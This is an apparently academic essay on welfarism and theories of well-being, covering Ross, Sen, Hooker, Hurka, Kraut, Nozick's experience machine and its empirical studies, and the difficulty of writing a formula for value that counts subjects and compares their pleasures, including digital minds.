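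Ross counted virtue among his four goods. He asked whether two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure would be equally good if everyone in one was thoroughly virtuous and everyone in the other highly vicious. He expected hedonists to object that virtuous people make one another happier, so the two worlds could not contain equal pleasure. Ross replied that the virtuous might suffer more disease, which would cancel out the difference.

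Some welfarists would say that virtue is part of well-being, so the virtuous are better off despite the disease. This is controversial even among people who think well-being has many parts. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker denies that living a morally good life is part of well-being. A welfarist who agrees with him has to call Ross's worlds equally good and explain our preference for the virtuous one as a habit, formed in a world where vicious people usually cause misery. An agent maximising well-being would then keep virtue only where it increased well-being.

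**Pleasure in another's pain.** Ross held that some pleasures, such as those of cruelty, are bad (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Welfarists usually answer that cruel pleasure is good for the person who feels it, but that cruelty is bad because of its effects. Harris gives this answer about a man who kicks a puppy for fun and happens to knock it out of the path of a car. He says the kick did some good, but a mind like the man's will reliably produce suffering, including the man's own.

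Imagine a man who spends his last hour alone, enjoying a film of what he wrongly believes to be real torture, so that his enjoyment has no effects on anyone else. Many people think it would be better if he were enjoying a comedy just as much. A welfarist has to say that it makes no difference. Cases with real victims are a harder problem for welfarists who simply add up well-being. If a victim loses 1,000 units and each spectator gains a tenth of a unit, then on their view 10,001 spectators are enough to make the torture an improvement. Prioritarians can give the victim's loss more weight, but a larger crowd may still outweigh it.

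**Liberty.** In 1979 Sen published an example that challenges welfarism however people's well-being is combined. It compares three states of a two-person society.

| State | What happens | Well-being of person 1 | Well-being of person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Person 1 goes hungry while person 2 eats a great deal | 4 | 10 |
| y | Person 2 has to give person 1 some food | 7 | 8 |
| z | They don't share the food, but person 1, a sadist, gets to torture person 2 | 7 | 8 |

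Most of us prefer y to x. A welfarist who agrees must also prefer z to x, because the well-being numbers for y and z are the same. This holds whether she adds the numbers, cares how equal they are or gives priority to the worse off.

She could object that liberty is part of well-being, so the figure for person 2 in z is too high. Sen could then improve person 2's health in z until the figure is 8 again. This works if gains in one part of well-being can make up for losses in another, which a theory that gives each person a single number normally allows.

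Campbell would say that our extra concern for liberty is a mistake. Liberty usually makes lives go better, so we come to value it for itself, a process that the philosopher L. W. Sumner calls co-option. This may well be how we came to value liberty, but it doesn't show that we are wrong to do so. People may love their children because this helped their ancestors' children survive, but it doesn't follow that children matter only as a means to survival. Campbell accepts that if a pluralist considers all this and still finds that liberty matters, neither has an argument that should persuade the other.

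### Causes of well-being and parts of it

Frankena's list contains many more candidates, such as truth, wisdom, love, a just distribution of goods and evils, self-expression, peace, power and the esteem of others. A welfarist can say that each matters only because it causes well-being or is part of someone's well-being. We can test these answers by imagining an agent that has the power to rearrange the world and aims only to produce as much well-being as possible.

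If friendship is only a cause of well-being, its place in that world depends on its price. Suppose that resources spent on friendship produce 3 units of well-being, and the same resources spent on a drug produce 3.1. If these rates stay constant, the agent does best by spending everything on the drug. Sidgwick may be right that we praise things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce, but a powerful agent could find cheaper ways to produce it. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked, raises a similar problem for a single life.)

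The agent could also change what people want. Harris imagines a utopia that doesn't suit everyone. Kim Jong Un, for example, enjoys his cognac less without millions starving outside his palace. Scientists give the whole species a painless "firmware update" that removes such preferences. Harris argues that if we care about something incompatible with the peak of human flourishing, we would see after the update that we had been wrong. This is easy to accept about Kim. But if the agent changed people so that they wanted only the drug, they would be glad of it too, and that wouldn't show that friendship had never mattered.

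If friendship is *part* of well-being, the agent has a reason to keep it even when the drug is cheaper, because losing friendship is itself a loss of well-being. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy as elements of well-being, and a welfarist can add more to protect most of what Frankena listed. This is the welfarist's best answer to Frankena, but it moves his list into the definition of well-being, which must then specify every item she wants to protect and how much each contributes.

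A just distribution fits neither answer well. Ross came to describe justice as a good that lies in relations between individuals, not in anyone's activities or enjoyments. If it is better in itself for virtuous people to be happy than for vicious people to be happy, then two worlds with the same amount of well-being can differ in value.

Harris doubts that anyone cares about fairness apart from its effects on experience. He mentions capuchin monkeys, which eat cucumber happily until they see another monkey getting grapes, and suggests that they just dislike how unfair treatment feels. But the monkey's own cucumber hasn't changed. The monkey feels bad because of what the other monkey gets, so the bad feeling cannot fully explain why it minds.

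### When a whole is worth more than its parts

Sidgwick argued that things like knowledge have no value apart from consciousness, and concluded that happiness is the whole of the good. In *Hedonism*, Moore replies that it is not enough to show that happiness must be part of the good. Even if knowledge alone is worth nothing, knowledge and pleasure together might be worth more than pleasure alone.

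Moore's name for a whole that is worth more or less than the sum of its parts was an organic unity. Suppose that a painting nobody sees is worth 1, that a feeling of admiration with nothing beautiful as its object is worth 2, and that admiration of the painting is worth 10. A specification that merely adds up a list has the form

V = w₁B + w₂A,

where B is 1 if the painting exists and A is 1 if someone feels admiration, and each is otherwise 0. To get the separate cases right, w₁ must be 1 and w₂ must be 2. The formula then gives 3 when someone admires the painting, and no choice of weights gets all three cases right.

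An agent using this formula would have no reason to bring the two goods together. If it were easier to lock the painting in a vault and produce the feeling with electrodes in the next room, the agent would do that and still score 3.

We can repair the formula by adding a third term:

V = B + 2A + 7C,

where C is 1 only if somebody admires the painting itself. C is not just B multiplied by A, because the painting and the feeling can both exist without having anything to do with each other. So the author of the specification has to say what it is for a feeling to be *about* a painting, which is a much harder thing to write down than either weight. Cruel pleasure would need a similar term with a minus sign.

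Welfarists can accept organic unities within a life, and say that a person's well-being need not be the sum of its elements. Hooker argues against the stronger view that elements must be combined to make a life go better. But organic unities can also include more than one life, as when a just distribution adds value to the happiness it distributes. Adding up well-being across people would miss that value, even with an accurate measure of each person's well-being.

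### Is "good for" a separate kind of value?

Moore denied that being good *for* someone is a separate kind of value, because he took "good for me" to mean only that my having something is good, period. Hurka (1987), in *‘Good’ and ‘Good for’*, went further and called the phrase "the curse of moral philosophy".

In his later paper, Hurka argues that a separate notion of what is good for individuals would be redundant. Suppose Anna believes that we should promote what is good, that only what is good for individuals is good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. Ben believes that we should promote what is good and that only pleasure is good. They will promote the same things, and Hurka cannot see what Anna's extra step adds.

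Anna may say that "for" expresses a relation to a particular person. Hurka agrees that something can be good for you only if it is related to you in some way. The happiness of strangers on a distant planet, for example, is not. But ordinary goodness can depend on relations too. If Anna thinks that nothing is good for a person unless it appeals to them, Ben can say that nothing in a person's life is good, period, unless it appeals to them. Anna may insist that the value itself, and not just its basis, is relative to a person, but Hurka finds this idea mysterious.

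Moore's version awkwardly implies that a criminal's punishment is good for him if it is good that he gets the punishment he deserves. The punishment would then be a good thing in his life, but it is hardly good for him. Hurka suggests adding a condition, such as that the thing must be good because it pleases the person or fulfils his desires.

Richard Kraut defends the notion of what is "good for" someone, but would rather give up the notion of what is good, period. He compares the latter to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in. Kraut describes a mathematician who teaches her son mathematics only because she thinks it is good, period, for mathematical knowledge to exist in him. She doesn't care whether he enjoys it or gains anything from it, and Kraut calls her motivation "chilly". Cosker-Rowland (2016), who defends the notion of goodness, period, reports that some philosophers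 think consequentialism, which judges acts by how good their outcomes are, would fail without this notion.

Hurka replies that the mother is wrong about which things are good. In his view, her son's enjoyment is good, period. It also makes the son's life better, and it may be worth more than the progress of mathematics. Kraut could answer that she would still not be valuing the enjoyment as good *for her son*. Kraut has a point, because we need some way to say whose life an event improves. When a father gives up a holiday to pay for his son's lessons, the father bears the loss even if the result is better overall. Hurka can say this too, by talking about what makes each life better. But then he needs an account of which goods make a life better and which, like deserved punishment, merely occur in it, and such an account is much the same as a theory of well-being.

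Hurka has a stronger argument against using "good for" alone. If one act would be better for Anna and another would be better for Ben, we can't choose between them without also knowing which outcome is better, period. Kraut holds that plants can flourish, but that we should save a human being before a plant. If each has developed 80 per cent of its capacities, the percentages can't explain why we should save the human being first. Hurka thinks Kraut has to judge that human capacities are better, period, or something close to it. Anyone who wrote a program to add up well-being would have to make a similar judgement about every sort of creature it counted.

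## What is well-being, and is it simpler than value?

A program that adds up well-being needs a theory of what well-being is. Such a theory has less to cover than a theory of value, because it can leave out anything that makes the world better without making anyone's life better, such as beauty nobody sees. So well-being might be simple even if value isn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual theories into three families. Hedonists hold that a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people, not just because people enjoy or want them. Each theory can be stated in a sentence, but using it to measure someone's well-being would require deciding what counts as pleasure,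 which desires matter, or what else is on the list.

### What do pleasures have in common?

Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depends mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. If h(t) is how pleasant a person's life is at time t, with pain as a negative number, her well-being over a life of length T is

W = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt.

This theory is about as short as a theory could be, but it leaves h unexplained. A hot bath is pleasant because it is warm and loosens the muscles. A mathematician solving a proof may be in a cold room with a stiff neck, but she enjoys seeing why the theorem is true. Bentham tended to treat pleasure as a kind of sensation, yet it is hard to find any sensation that these two experiences share. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem, and it matters here because we need to know what pleasures have in common to say what we are adding up.

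Some hedonists insist that pleasures do share a felt quality. Roger Crisp compares pleasantness to colour. Red and blue look different, but both are colours, and we don't expect to find plain colour as a separate part of each. Ben Bramble proposed in 2013 that pleasant experiences share a feeling so faint and spread out that we easily miss it when we look for it. Hewitt needs an answer of this kind too, because her analytic hedonism identifies goodness with a quality that all pleasant experiences have.

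Crisp's comparison explains how very different experiences can all be pleasant, but pleasure, unlike being coloured, comes in amounts. A hedonist needs to be able to say how much more pleasant the bath was than the proof. The feeling Bramble describes could come in amounts, but if people often fail to notice it, their reports are a poor guide to how much of it there is.

Other philosophers look for the common element in our attitude to the experience. Fred Feldman thinks a sensation is a pleasure if the person is pleased to be having it for its own sake. Heathwood thinks the relevant attitude is desire, so a sensation is pleasant if the person wants it for its own sake while feeling it. Hooker defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely because of how they feel. Nozick gave a looser definition in 1989, which requires only that the person want a feeling *partly* for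 its felt qualities, whatever those are.

The choice between "solely" and "partly" affects which experiences count as pleasures. If the mathematician likes her moment of insight partly for how it feels and partly because the theorem matters, it is a pleasure on Nozick's definition but may not be on Hooker's. Nozick also accepted that a masochist who wants pain for its own felt quality finds it pleasurable, which he called awkward, though no more so than masochism. Defining pleasures as the experiences people want to continue would include diving in a deep, narrow cave, which few people would call pleasurable.

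Attitudes solve the heterogeneity problem, because people can want both the bath and the proof for the way each feels. But a hedonist who follows Heathwood has to find out what a person wants before working out how pleasant that person's life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the line between hedonism and desire theory then becomes hard to draw. The main remaining difference is that this hedonist counts only people's desires about experiences they are currently having. Feldman can reply that being pleased is not the same as wanting, but then he needs another account of what being pleased is.

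Hedonists also disagree about how to combine pleasures. Imagine choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels one very faint pleasure and lives as long as you like. If the human life is worth 100 units a year and the oyster's a thousandth of a unit, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after eight million years. Many people would still choose the human life. Mill's solution was that some pleasures are of a higher quality, and that no amount of the lower kind is worth as much. This requires someone to decide which pleasures are higher, and Nozick asked whether some of the higher pleasures are higher than others.

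Nozick thought the order of events also matters. Suppose one person's happiness goes 2, 4, 6, 8 over four periods and another's goes 8, 6, 4, 2. Both total 20, but he expected most of us to prefer the life that improves, and even to give up some happiness to get it. A hedonist can reject both amendments and keep the short formula, but she then has to say that people who prefer the human life or the improving life are mistaken.

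### The experience machine

Nozick's best-known argument challenges all mental-state theories, including hedonism, which hold that a person's well-being depends only on her mental states. He imagines an experience machine that gives people any experiences they like. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, but she would not know this. It would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else could plug in too, so she would have no duty to stay out and look after them. In the 1974 version she comes out every two years to choose more experiences, and in the 1989 version the choice is for the rest of her life.

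Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make. He then imagined more machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced. He still objected, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

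The conclusion doesn't follow directly from our refusal, since most people might want something that isn't good for them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out a more careful version:

1. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.

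The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* adds that the best explanation for people's refusal to enter the machine is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested whether people prefer reality, and whether they might refuse for some other reason.

In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. One group heard that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Another group heard that in reality they were millionaires in Monaco, and 50 per cent chose to stay.

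The prison result is easy to explain, because prison is unpleasant. The Monaco result is harder to explain, because a millionaire's life there is real and presumably very enjoyable, so people who cared about reality, pleasure or both should have left the machine. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they know, whether it is real or not. This is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

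Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's samples were small and that his scenarios treated relationships differently from Nozick's. Someone who leaves the machine may lose everyone she knows, and wanting to keep her friends isn't obviously a bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard defends his interpretation again and adds risk aversion as another possible influence. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life know that it is virtual and meet other real people in it, so we can learn little from their experience about a life of complete deception.

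Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. About a third of those 66 ignored the terms of the thought experiment when giving their reasons, for example by worrying that the machine might go wrong.

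Weijers then tried to remove the status quo. In his new scenario a stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, about 55 per cent of the students picked the machine. (Weijers's notes give 77 respondents. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gives 82, which doesn't fit the percentage.)

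An earlier round of the study in 2011 helps show how much of this change comes from the status quo. In that round, 48 per cent of 93 students recommended the machine to a stranger who had not divided his life in this way, and 60 per cent of 124 recommended it to one who had. This 12-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Taken at face value, it is about a third of the gap between the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's machine and the 55 per cent who chose it for Boris. The rest must come from other changes, such as asking about a stranger and stressing how enjoyable the machine is.

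Rowland points out that someone can think reality is good for Boris and still recommend the machine because it offers him much more pleasure. De Brigard's figures fit this idea, since far more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison. So Rowland rewrote the story to make Boris equally happy either way and put it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90 per cent) said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

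The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People who thought the lives were equally good should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 participants wrote that they would have ticked a third box.

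A better objection is the freebie problem. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true, and think that if it is false, contact with reality is worth 5 units. If both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality loses you no pleasure and has an expected benefit of 0.05 units, so you should choose it. Almost everyone could therefore choose real life while believing that contact with reality probably has no value. But Rowland's participants had to explain their answers, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral opinions influence these comparisons, because people can help others in the real world but not in a tank. People were told to ignore that difference, but they may not have managed to.

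Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared Nozick's experience machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. Only 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine, while 53 per cent accepted the pill. The pill makes people feel better without cutting them off from the world, so the result fits Nozick's view that people want contact with reality. But participants may also have preferred the pill because pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

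Philosophers can't simply rely on their own trained judgment. When Guido Löhr (2018) tested them on several versions of the experience machine, they were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had failed to imagine the scenario as described.

These experiments show that the 84 per cent refusal rate for Nozick's machine is weak evidence against hedonism, because many people refuse for irrelevant reasons. The experiments do not give hedonism much support either. Most of the students who chose the machine for Boris were choosing a far more enjoyable life, and someone who values reality to some extent could make the same choice. Hedonists must hold that contact with reality adds nothing at all to well-being. Rowland's study comes closest to testing this claim, and its results count somewhat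 against it.

### Getting what you want

Many philosophers take the experience machine as a reason to prefer a desire theory. Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by floating in a tank and believing she has written one. Desire theory also attracted economists, who found pleasure hard to measure but could observe what people chose and how much they would pay for it.

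In its simplest form the theory has one rule. Let sᵢ be the strength of a person's i-th desire, and let fᵢ be 1 if the desire is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated. Then

W = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

The rule is short, but what is good for a particular person is as complicated as what she wants. She may want her daughter to be safe, her coffee to be hot and her novel to be funny without being cruel. To decide whether the last desire is satisfied, we need to know what she means by cruel. A program would not need to store all this in advance if it could find her desires by examining her, but somebody would have to write the part that finds them.

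The rule also has to specify which desires count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a series of proposals and a problem case for each.

| Desires that count | Troublesome case | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has now | A boy whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub wants to shoot himself to get back at her | Consider the desires of his whole life |
| All the desires in a life, added up | A person takes an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but satisfies a strong craving every morning | Give priority to desires about life as a whole |
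| Mainly desires about life as a whole | An orphan who grew up in a monastery chooses to remain a monk, with no idea what working as a gardener would be like | Consider what he would want if he were fully informed |
| Desires that would survive full information | A brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count blades of grass | No agreed repair |

Derek Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that causes addicts severe suffering when they go without it. Over fifty years, an addict satisfies more than 18,000 strong desires for the drug. If we measured her well-being by simply adding up her satisfied desires, addiction could be one of the best things that ever happened to her, yet most of us would rather not become addicted.

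Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed versions of the theory that rely on informed desires. These versions deal well with simple mistakes. A woman who wants a drink only because she doesn't know it is poisoned would not want it if she knew. The monk is a harder case because he lacks more than a fact or two. To apply the theory to him, we have to work out what he would want if he understood lives very unlike his own, which depends on how his mind would respond to information it has never received.

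Suppose a man doesn't want to be a gardener now, but would want to be one in some hypothetical situation. If we give him a garden, we satisfy none of his actual desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that anyone who says the garden benefits him anyway has abandoned desire theory, and is using hypothetical desires to find out what belongs on an objective list of goods.

Desire theories need another clause to handle desires about things remote from one's own life. Someone may want the number of stars in the galaxy to be even, but it is hard to believe that her life goes better if it is. A desire theorist can respond by counting only desires about one's own life. But suppose a mother wants her son to be alive and happy, and he dies abroad without her ever finding out. Many people think her life has gone worse, although her desire was about his life. The clause has to exclude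 the desire about the stars but include the mother's desire about her son, and it isn't obvious how to write it.

Hooker describes an amateur detective who spends her last five years trying to find out what happened to a missing child. She dies wrongly believing that she has succeeded. Hedonists think the failure itself made no difference to her well-being, because she never found out about it. Desire theorists can say that it did make a difference, which many people find more plausible. So desire theorists can't solve the problem of the stars by counting only desires whose satisfaction the person knows about.

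Desires also change. A child may want to become a firefighter even if she later prefers something else, and then grow up to be happy as a teacher. It seems wrong to count the child's unmet desire against how well the adult's life goes. But if we ignore past desires altogether, a dying parent's own good gives us no reason to keep our promises to her about what will happen to her children. A rule for weighing past, present and future desires would have to handle both cases, as well as Parfit's addict.

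Some desire theorists accept that counting grass really is best for the mathematician if she is fully informed and free of neurosis. This keeps the theory short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more general objection, which it traces to Aristotle. We want to write a great novel because we think doing so would be good, so satisfying the desire can't be what makes it good. That sounds right about novels but less so about ice cream. A person who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't usually think chocolate is better independently of her liking it.

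The experience machine may be a problem for desire theorists too. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that it isn't. In Weijers's survey, 13 of the 79 students were willing to enter Nozick's machine. If they meant it, and would still want to enter when fully informed, a desire theorist has to say that life in the machine would be good for them. Nozick himself thought that we want contact with reality because it is important, not that it is good because we want it.

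### Who writes the list?

Objective-list theorists can agree with Nozick by putting contact with reality, or something that requires it, on the list. Hooker uses a test to choose the five elements of his list (pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy). He imagines two lives for the same person that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of something, such as knowledge. If that life would be better for her, he looks for the best explanation. It might be better only because the knowledge brought her more pleasure or better friendships. But knowledge also sometimes spoils pleasures and ends friendships, so we can imagine two lives with equal pleasure and equally good friendships. If the life with more knowledge still seems better, Hooker concludes that knowledge is good for her in itself.

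His list is much shorter than Frankena's, but several of its terms need explaining. Following Hurka, he counts an achievement as more significant the more extended and difficult it is. Knowledge is more important if it explains a lot, so the basic truths of physics matter more than old batting averages. Yet knowing your own failings can benefit you more than knowing physics. A program based on the list would need a way to compare difficulty across music, farming and mathematics, and a way to tell which facts are close enough to a person to count as self-knowledge.

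Autonomy is even harder to define. Hooker asks whether it consists in acting on desires one wants to have or on one's own value judgments, and whether those judgments must themselves be autonomous or at least sensible. He finds the question too difficult to settle in his essay, so he assumes that a person is autonomous to the extent that she has a variety of important options, chooses among them according to her values, and has thought about those values at least once. Someone who defined autonomy differently would have a different theory of well-being, even if the five words on the list were the same.

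The test shows at most that something counts, not how much, because it compares lives that differ in only one element. Real choices usually affect more than one. A woman who takes a demanding job in another city may gain achievement and lose friends. If we simply add the elements up, we need a scale for each of the five and four ratios between them, such as how much friendship is worth a given amount of achievement. If the ratios depend on how much of each good she already has, we need many more.

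We could let each person set her own weights by asking which trade-offs she would accept. But then her well-being depends on her preferences, which brings back the problems of uninformed and changing desires. If somebody else sets the weights, the theory may imply that a life is going well even though the person living it would gladly exchange it for another. Critics call such theories elitist. Someone can hold such a theory and still oppose forcing anyone to live by it, which answers the worry about coercion but doesn't tell us which weights are correct.

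Critics also say that a list can alienate people from their own good. Suppose a hermit has devoted friends whose company he neither enjoys nor wants. It is hard to believe they make his life better. Parfit and others have suggested a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits a person only if he enjoys or wants it. This avoids the problem, but anyone writing a specification then needs a theory of pleasure or desire as well as the list.

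A deeper difficulty is explaining what the items on the list have in common. Hurka and other perfectionists answer that each develops human nature. This would make the theory much shorter if we had a short account of human nature that included our capacity for knowledge and left out our capacity for deceit. Other philosophers suggest that the items meet basic needs. A list theorist can also say that the items have nothing in common except that each makes life go better in its own way. That position is consistent, but it gives us no rule for deciding what else belongs on the list. Many philosophers would include the appreciation of beauty, for example, but Hooker does not.

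### One theory, or several?

T. M. Scanlon (1998) doubted that anyone would find a theory that unifies the elements of well-being and shows how to compare them, because the comparisons depend so much on context. Anna Alexandrova went further in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), arguing that "well-being" means different things in different settings and that researchers need separate theories for separate purposes.

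Doctors who ask about a patient's well-being usually want to know about pain and whether the patient can manage daily life. Economists often use the term to mean how far people can satisfy their preferences. Neither is a good way to judge how a toddler is doing. Alexandrova and Ramesh Raghavan proposed that children do well if they develop the abilities suited to their age and engage with the world as children should, for example with curiosity and emotional security. An adult could lack that kind of curiosity and still be doing well.

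Her view also explains some everyday remarks. A nurse says a patient is doing well because her wound is healing. That evening, an old friend of the patient says she is doing badly because her marriage is falling apart. Both seem to be right, and they are not contradicting each other if "doing well" has a different standard in each conversation.

Someone who believes in a single theory of well-being can explain this more simply. The nurse is talking about the patient's health, which is one part or cause of her well-being, and the friend is talking about the whole. In the same way, a pain score and a household's income could both be proxies for one thing, which researchers measure differently because they have different evidence and can change different things. Most philosophers assume that one account applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps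 AI systems. A believer in a single theory can add that we need an overall standard when the narrower ones conflict. For example, the parents of a sick child may have to choose between a treatment that relieves her pain and one that lets her go to school with her friends, and they want to know which would be better for her overall, not just as a patient or as a pupil.

This is a strong reply, because people do make such comparisons, often well. Alexandrova can answer that the parents' question has its own context and standard, and that their ability to answer it doesn't show that the same standard applies to a pensioner or a national economy. Some philosophers who are not contextualists also reject a single account. Anthony Skelton, for instance, has argued for one theory of well-being for children and another for adults.

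There may be a single theory of well-being, but nobody has yet stated one that settles the cases in this debate. If Alexandrova is right, a specification needs several definitions of well-being and a rule for deciding which one applies. That rule would have to set the age at which a child's curiosity stops being part of her well-being, and cover the case of a sixteen-year-old in hospital who wants to refuse treatment.

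## If value is defined by mental states, where does the complexity go?

Suppose that hedonists are right about well-being, and that welfarists are right that nothing else is good in itself. Value then has about the shortest formula anyone could hope for. We take the integral that gives the well-being in a single life on Bentham's view, and add it up over every subject. The value of a world w is

V(w) = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt,

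where hᵢ(t) is how pleasant subject i's experience is at time t. A programmer could write this rule in a few minutes if somebody gave her two other programs. One would take a physical description of a world and find the subjects in it, meaning the things that have experiences. The other would work out how pleasant each subject's experience is at each moment. Nobody knows how to write either of them.

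### What the formula takes for granted

The program that finds subjects needs a criterion for which physical systems have experiences. We are confident that adult humans do and rocks don't, but much less sure about crabs and computers. If an ordinary program stores a number under the name "pleasure", hardly anyone would think that changing the number from 10 to 100 makes the world better. But if a machine really did feel pleasure, and we removed its memory, its intelligence and its other abilities one at a time until only the number was left, the criterion would have to specify when the pleasure stopped, or how quickly it faded.

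The criterion also has to specify where one subject ends and another begins. If each half of a brain counted as a separate subject, one person's headache might count twice.

The program for h has to recognise pleasure in a hot bath and in a mathematical proof, although philosophers disagree about what the two have in common. It then has to measure how much pleasure there is, and the "dt" in the formula could mean either clock time or how long the experience seems to last. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between them as an open question. If a digital mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, what seems to it like an hour of enjoying music lasts 3.6 seconds by the clock, so the choice changes this mind's contribution to V by a factor of a thousand. The institute also asks whether consciousness comes in degrees, in which case two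 equally intense pains might differ in how conscious they are.

Someone also has to decide where zero lies, meaning which experiences are neutral. Suppose we can either give one person an hour at level 5 or create five people who each have an hour at level 1.2. Creating the five people gives the higher total, 6 units against 5. But if we have set the neutral point half a unit too low, the true totals are 3.5 for the five people and 4.5 for the one, so the ranking reverses.

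The rule for adding up pleasure is easy to write, but not everyone accepts it. Dividing the total by the number of subjects gives average pleasure, which takes only a few more characters to write. Adding a mildly happy person to a very happy world raises the total but lowers the average, so two specifications with almost the same text can imply that very different futures are best.

### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

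Suppose option A gives Anna 1 unit of pleasure and Ben none, while option B gives Anna none and Ben 0.6. The totals are 1 and 0.6, so A is better. But if we had measured Ben's pleasure on a scale with numbers twice as large, B would total 1.2 and be better than A. Multiplying Ben's numbers by anything more than 5/3 reverses the ranking.

We can't work out which scale is right from any choice Ben makes for himself, because doubling all his numbers doesn't change which option he prefers. If he prefers two hours at 0.6 to one hour at 1, he still prefers the two hours when the numbers become 1.2 and 2. His answers to a questionnaire don't settle it either, because his "nine out of ten" for pain might be what Anna would call a four.

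Hedonists can reply that pleasure is a real quantity, so there is a correct ratio between Anna's scale and Ben's even if their choices don't reveal it. They may be right, and this gives them an advantage over desire theorists, who find it harder to explain what would make one person's desire as strong as another's. But the program for h then has to calculate the ratio from facts about the two brains, and all the obvious methods have problems.

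We could give everyone the same range, from −1 for the worst experience they can have to 1 for the best. Someone whose feelings are always faint would then count as much as someone whose feelings are overwhelming. If oysters can feel anything, an oyster's best moment would count as much as a human's. Counting active neurons avoids this, but implies that a toothache is worse for a person with a bigger brain. Measuring how strongly a feeling holds the subject's attention is more promising, since intense pain is hard to ignore. Yet a simple animal might give all its attention to a faint feeling, and it isn't clear that its full attention amounts to as much as ours.

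Without a general method, we would need a separate number to set each person's scale. A table of these numbers for the eight billion people now alive, at ten bits each, would take ten gigabytes and would not cover anyone born later.

Comparing humans with machines raises the same difficulty. *Aggregation, trade-offs, and uncertainties in AI wellbeing* (Kim, 2025) considers symmetric methods, which treat human and AI well-being as equally significant. To give equal amounts of well-being equal weight, we first have to know when a machine has as much of it as a person.

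### Do exact copies count twice?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). Suppose someone copies a brain that is in severe pain, at level −10, and the copy lasts an hour. V falls by 10 under Duplication but doesn't change under Unification, in which case there would be no hedonistic objection to making the copy.

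Bostrom defends Duplication partly by considering an infinite universe, which he thinks the evidence suggests we live in. In such a universe, random physical processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, any pain we could cause would already exist elsewhere, so torture would add no pain to the world. Even in a smaller universe, Unification would imply that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

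He also has an argument about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of radiation from the early universe at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments read 3.1 instead. We trust our reading because correct readings should be much more common than mistaken ones. But if exactly similar experiences counted only once, there would presumably be as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and our reading would be very weak evidence of the true temperature.

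Arnold Zuboff, who defends Unification, imagines two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons swap small matching parts until the brains have exchanged all their matter. If you started as one of them, there was no moment when you crossed the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could simply be two streams of experience throughout, whichever one we call you. That reply seems sufficient. Most people are also surer that torture always adds pain than of any theory about identical experiences.

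Accepting Duplication makes the program that counts subjects more complicated. Suppose a computer runs a program that has experiences, and engineers split the computer lengthwise through every wire and component, first inserting a thin sheet of insulation and then moving the halves apart. On Duplication, the two resulting computers have two streams of experience. Bostrom thinks the second stream begins when the insulation goes in, even if no current was crossing the middle before. Until then, current would have flowed through the lower half of a wire if the upper half were blocked, and the insulation prevents this. So the number of subjects depends partly on what would have happened under other conditions, and a complete record of the signals in the machine would not be enough to calculate V.

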